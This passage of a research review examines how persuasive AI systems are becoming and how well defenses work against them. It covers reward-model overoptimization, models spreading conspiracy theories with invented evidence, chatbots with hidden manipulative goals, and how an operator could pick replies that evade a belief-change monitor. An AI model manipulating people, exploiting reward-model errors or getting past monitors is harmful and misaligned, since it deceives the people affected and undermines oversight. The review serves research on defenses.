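The formula assumes that r stays the same however many drafts the system considers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested what happens when a search selects heavily for high scores from an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, used them to pick from as many as 60,000 answers, and checked how the large model scored the ones they picked.

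The true score rose at first and then fell. It followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero when d is twice as large. If 12 drafts happened to be the best number for some reward model, choosing among about 1,400 would be no better than picking one at random, and choosing among more would be worse.

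Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. If the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, a higher score still means a better answer on average, though by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons in which longer answers won may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping. In persuasion, a reward model might learn to score replies higher for making more claims, and then give the top score to a reply with so many claims that people don't read it.

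A fall is not certain. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists steady improvement as one of four possible patterns. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. They also recommend retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback as the optimized model changes, which a company with many users could do continuously.

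More data has slowly diminishing returns, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that under similar assumptions the gain can't exceed

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K measures how far the search moves the model from its original behavior, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, searching harder can't raise this limit. The researchers tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a language model as the judge. The best achievable gain rose in line with √(log M), which accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation.

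If each of the 30 million chats that Barnes imagined counted as one comparison, going from 56,283 comparisons to 30 million would raise the limit by only about a quarter with p = 1, or by about half with p = 0.001. The limit applies to choosing among answers of normally distributed quality, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from a model that learns to write a different kind of answer.

### What could hold persuasion back

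Feedback from people is slower and noisier than feedback from a language model. Barnes acknowledged that asking people for their opinion straight after a conversation is a poor training signal, because it captures what they say then, not what they will believe or do later. Training on lasting change would avoid this problem but be much harder. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the difference between two messages shrinks in proportion, a 2-point difference becomes 0.3 points. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, detecting it would take about 74,000 people per message instead of 1,600, and researchers would have to recontact them all months later.

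People's limited attention restricts the total effect even if each conversation becomes more persuasive. In the eight-week field trial, 40% of the covert group never saw the chatbot mention its subject. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them, so audience size can matter more than persuasiveness.

Firm prior beliefs also seem to protect people from persuasion, though simple disagreement does not. The most persuasive conversations in 2025 moved opponents of a policy by over 26 points, further than they moved the average participant. But the AI campaigners in the 2024 American presidential race moved support by only 2 to 3 points, probably because voters had already heard a lot about both candidates. Barnes argues that people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly, so evolution should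 have left few easy ways to manipulate us. This argument is weaker for AI, because our ancestors never faced a speaker who could produce dozens of claims in a few minutes.

If two equally strong systems argue opposite sides to the same audience, their effects might cancel out, so making both stronger need not change the average opinion. The large trials gave each participant only one persuader, so they don't show how much the effects would cancel. Kokotajlo expected unequal access to the best tools, which would favor the ideologies with the most money and data. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even with equal access, the companies that build the models could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

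### Extending the published trend

Among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, persuasion was 1.59 points higher for each tenfold increase in training compute. The table extrapolates this trend, and the separate trends for two groups of models, beyond the largest models of that time.

| Models used to fit the trend | 10 times the computing power | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
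| All models | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.8 |
| Open models with the same chat training | +1.8 | +3.7 | +5.5 |
| Models post-trained by their developers | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 |

The last row may be the most relevant to commercial chatbots, but it is also the least certain, with a 95% interval of −3.5 to +5.6 points for a thousandfold increase. Even on the overall trend, doubling the 13.9-point effect of 2026 would take more than 500 million times as much computing power.

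The trend could prove too low for several reasons. It accounts only for computing power, and new post-training methods can increase persuasiveness further, as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests. A model could also discover a strategy that people have not used or could not carry out.

The effect of long relationships is a larger unknown. Barnes argued that persuasion is limited mainly by a lack of personal time with the listener, and that friends and partners probably influence people far more than canvassers do. A companion or assistant that someone talks to every day could provide that time, and a trend fitted to nine-minute conversations doesn't measure the effect this would have. Voice and video could also make systems more persuasive, although video has added little to political messages so far, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which attentive listening did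 not make video conversations more persuasive.

Extrapolating the trend could also overestimate how persuasive stronger systems will be. Opinion scales end at 100, so a straight-line trend can't continue forever, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories that people have hard psychological limits on how far they can be persuaded. They found no sign of such a ceiling yet: across a roughly 60,000-fold range in computing power, a curve predicted the results no better than a straight line. But the range only extends to models from early 2025, and a ceiling could lie just beyond it.

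For a single text conversation, the trend and the selection formula both suggest further gains of a few points rather than tens of points, unless reward models become much more accurate. Neither calculation covers months of contact with a trusted system, and researchers have not yet collected most of the evidence needed to tell whether such contact would produce much larger effects.

### Observations that would decide between the two cases

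Lasting persuasion would be the most important sign of further growth. Researchers could test for this by repeating the 5-to-10-month follow-up with each new generation of models. If the immediate effect rose to 20 points but the later effect stayed near 2, the additional agreement produced by stronger models would be mostly temporary.

Another test is whether AI can persuade without making many claims. When restricted to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than coached debaters. If a newer model clearly beat them under the same restrictions, its arguments would have to be better or better chosen. That kind of improvement can continue further than adding claims, since people can read only so much.

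Success with people who have been warned about the AI would be even stronger evidence. Barnes proposed a test in which people are told that an AI may lie, manipulate them and show them fake videos, and can then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them trust it more than other sources for the next few days. Participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them and still moved toward its candidate, but the shift was small and far short of the trust that Barnes's test requires.

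Researchers could also test selection directly by comparing the best of 12 drafts with the best of 1,000 on real people. For the open models, the formula predicts that the gain would double from about 2.3 to 4.6 points. By the same sample-size rule, about 1,200 people per version would be enough to detect the difference. If the gain stayed flat or fell, that would mean the search had started to select for the reward model's errors, and better data on people would help more than a larger search.

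## Tests of defenses

A defense against optimized persuasion can act on the model that writes the messages, the channel that carries them or the person who reads them. Researchers have tested several defenses on people, and some cut the persuasive effect by half or more. In nearly all these tests, though, the persuader did not try to get around the defense, which a determined persuader would do.

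### Constraining the model

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans in total, on whether safeguards can stop a model from spreading false beliefs. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact-check classified about 91% of the theories as false.

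One experiment told the model to use only accurate arguments. The others allowed it to invent evidence.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
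| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When models could lie, truth had no consistent advantage in average belief change, but it more often produced large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Truth also had more effect on what people were willing to post. In the last experiment, arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would publicly post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

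The accuracy instruction cut false persuasion by roughly two-thirds, from 11.9 to 4.6 points, and left true persuasion almost unchanged. Part of the drop came from the model changing sides in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest for the overall average to be 4.6. Weaker persuasion when the model did promote the theory therefore explains a little over half of the drop.

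This comparison is between separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those in the accuracy experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But both groups responded about equally to arguments against the theories, so age probably does not explain the difference.

The remaining effect came largely from true statements that gave a false impression, because the model could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context. Even in the most accurate quarter of the constrained conversations, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points. GPT-4o did this without searching for the most misleading facts. A model trained on people's reactions under the same accuracy rule could probably raise belief more, and a fact-checker would find no false claims.

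An operator who controls the model can also remove the rule, which was only a few sentences in its instructions. Safeguards built in by training are harder to remove, but they vary a lot between models. The standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. GPT-5.2, given the same permission to lie, argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points instead of rising. Someone who can only write prompts for GPT-5.2 would have to find a way around this behaviour, but someone who has a model's weights can retrain it. The research organization FAR.AI made the version of GPT-4o without safeguards by retraining.

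### Limiting and monitoring the channel

A platform that doesn't control the model could still limit how much it writes and how fast. This would probably work at first, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues slowed down and kept brief in 2026 only matched coached debaters. But an AI as persuasive as a trained debater could still talk to thousands of people at once.

A persuader could also adapt to a length limit by making more claims per word. In one condition of *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, the model had to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. Its output fell by half, from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, but the number of claims fell only by a third, from about 26 to 18. If each claim added the 0.30 points of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025, the shorter replies would be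 about 2.5 points less persuasive. A limit on each message also doesn't stop a persuader from sending more messages the next day.

Another option is to monitor conversations for signs that an AI is changing someone's beliefs. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Jocelyn Shen and colleagues asked people to rate a belief before and after getting everyday advice from GPT-4o, which sometimes had a hidden goal. Several language models then read the transcripts and estimated how far each person's belief had moved. Their estimates correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, but were systematically wrong about the size of the shifts. *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, a summary of the study, gives GPT-4o the highest correlation, at 0.436. Scores from most programs designed to detect manipulative language had almost no correlation with belief change, and the best reached 0.137.

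With a correlation of 0.436, the monitor's predictions account for about 19% of the variation in belief change. Even with systematic errors corrected, its typical error would be only 10% smaller than if it predicted the average change for everyone. An auditor could use it to compare two chatbots over thousands of conversations, but not to determine whether a chatbot has manipulated a particular person.

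Such a monitor would also be useful to a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same kind of model, one that predicts belief change from a transcript, to select persuasive replies. An operator with access to the monitor could search for replies that persuade people but get a low score. Many such replies would exist if the monitor does not account for four-fifths of the variation. Keeping the monitor secret and retraining it often would make them harder to find.

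The obvious channel defense for images is to filter or re-encode them before anyone sees them. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that JPG compression often restored much of a classifier's accuracy after small perturbations, but not after larger ones. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) examined five methods, including cropping, compression and reducing the number of colour levels. Both studies measured the effect on classifiers, and nobody appears to have tested whether filtering an altered image protects human viewers.

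Compressing or filtering images would probably offer little protection. JPG compression mainly discards detail that people hardly notice, so it tends to keep whatever influenced them. The strongest image effects came from changes made with robust models, which often look like parts of real objects. A filter that removed a dog's ear from a picture of a cat would have to remove real ears too. The faint perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues tested seem easier to filter out, but their search had already selected changes that survived rotation, shrinking and shifting, and an attacker could also select for changes that survive compression.

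Reranking feeds has more direct support, since moving hostile posts down the feed made X users slightly warmer toward the opposing party. However, people who write such posts could learn to word them so that the filter misses them.

### Labels and the dislike of AI campaigners

Many proposed rules would require labels on AI-generated content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but they were randomly labeled as the work of an expert AI model, labeled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabeled.

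The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, so a plainer label could have a different effect. The researchers also chose issues on which few people have firm opinions.

Labels are more effective against misleading images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with fake images. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. In the first experiment, labeling the image only as AI-generated reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while labeling it as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27.

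The difference between text and images makes sense. A photograph is evidence because a camera recorded something, so learning that a computer made it removes the reason to believe it. But the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels disclosing a commercial motive also did not work well. Even with "Sponsored" labels in view, participants scored only 35% on a measure of how accurately they identified the promoted books. After the researchers told participants everything, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points.

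People do object to AI campaigners in principle. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. The researchers varied whether a person or a chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

| Effect of a chatbot instead of a person, on a seven-point scale | United States | Britain |
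|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid future contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Feeling that the contact threatens one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

This penalty might deter a campaign that cares about its reputation. It would not protect the people who talk to the chatbot, since they were as willing to take part with a chatbot as with a person. A campaign can also avoid the penalty by hiding its use of a chatbot. A law requiring disclosure would help keep the penalty in place, even if the label did not make the messages less persuasive.

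### Warnings and advance training

Warnings that AI can be used to persuade have worked better than labels identifying a message as AI-written. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a model that argued for one side of a political issue. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

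The warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 59%. Telling people which side the AI would take, in addition to warning them, made no significant difference. Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

The 48% is an average of the percentage reductions across topics and strategies. The average reduction in points was 2.1, about a quarter of the 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two averages weight the topics differently, so on topics where the AI was most persuasive, the warning may have reduced the shift by closer to a quarter than a half. The experiments didn't test whether the warning makes people resist accurate information from an AI as much as misleading information.

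In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested warnings shown during a conversation. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing them toward risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click to see the tactic and the hidden motive behind it. Beliefs in this group moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, 78% less than the 15.3 points in the control group.

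This result probably overstates what a real product could do, because the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, which a hostile operator would not share. The researchers also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two of them agreed with each other at 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11. The experiment had no group that saw only the general notice, so it is unclear how much the accurate tags added. If most of the benefit came from the notice, a defense without access to the chatbot's plan might still help.

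A smaller trial, *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings from a working detector. It had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with an AI that sometimes steered them, for instance through flattery or by favouring a brand. Without help, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings at the moment of detection lowered this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from no help. Briefing people in advance had no significant effect either, but with about 30 people per condition, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

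When the researchers asked people to flag manipulative replies, 80% never flagged one, and the warnings that reduced compliance did not increase flagging. Noticing manipulation and resisting it therefore seem to be partly separate. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than they weakened people's plans to follow its advice.

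Training programmes mostly teach people to recognize tactics. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes letting people practise on examples of AI failures, on the model of "inoculation" against propaganda, in which people meet a weakened form of a misleading argument so that they can resist the full version later. The paper does not report a trial of training against an AI persuader. An earlier field experiment showed short inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped people recognize the tactic, but helped them tell true from false only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

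An adaptive persuader could respond to a warning by admitting bias, conceding a few points to the other side or presenting itself as the exception. None of these trials tested such replies, and Smith and colleagues told their chatbot to back off when people resisted. Warnings may also become less effective with repetition, since computer security research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues has found that people get used to them.

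### Correcting beliefs afterwards

Costello and colleagues tested whether a correction could undo an AI's persuasion. After each conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory, they told participants that the AI might have lied. A second AI then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. With the standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its initial level.

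People who heard only the case against the theory ended lower still, 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting beliefs. Roughly 6 to 10 points of the false conversation's effect may therefore have remained after the correction, although the correction addressed specific false claims, while the other conversations argued against the whole theory. Conditions for the correction were also ideal, because it followed immediately and the second AI knew everything the first had said, including its instructions. A fact-checker usually responds later and has to guess which claims a person has heard.

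False videos seem harder to correct. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that fake videos still influenced viewers who were warned that the videos were fake and believed the warning. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes another study, in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to politicians' reputations. Results from Akbulut and colleagues hint that a persuader could make correction even harder by teaching people in advance to distrust anyone who might correct the falsehood.

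### Laws and company policies

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways. These bans have applied since February 2025. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

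The main ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can't excuse a manipulative chatbot by showing that the chatbot learned its tactics without instruction. But the ban requires significant harm, which probably excludes most of the effects in this field, such as a shift of a few points on a policy question or a person choosing a promoted e-book. Misleading people with true facts would also be hard to prosecute, since much ordinary advertising and campaigning does the same.

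Google DeepMind has gone further than other leading developers in treating manipulation as a risk to measure. King explains that its exploratory threshold concerns models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. In its published tests, the company instructed the model to manipulate but did not train it to do so or select the best of many drafts. An operator who did either might manipulate people more effectively with the same model than the tests suggest.

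In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safety requirements for its most capable models. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic said in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a similar purpose, that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it. Anthropic's usage policy bans deceptive influence campaigns, and its published principles for Claude include an instruction not to manipulate people.

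Costello and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 23.2 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused. These results show that such policy documents are a poor guide to a model's behaviour. A regulator would learn more by testing released models on people, or at least on standard prompts like those in the study.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* concludes that an AI company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, which would make it easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. This is somewhat reassuring about large companies whose products outsiders can test. It is less reassuring about someone who runs an open model on their own computers, because no company policy applies there and a regulator would first have to find out who was responsible.
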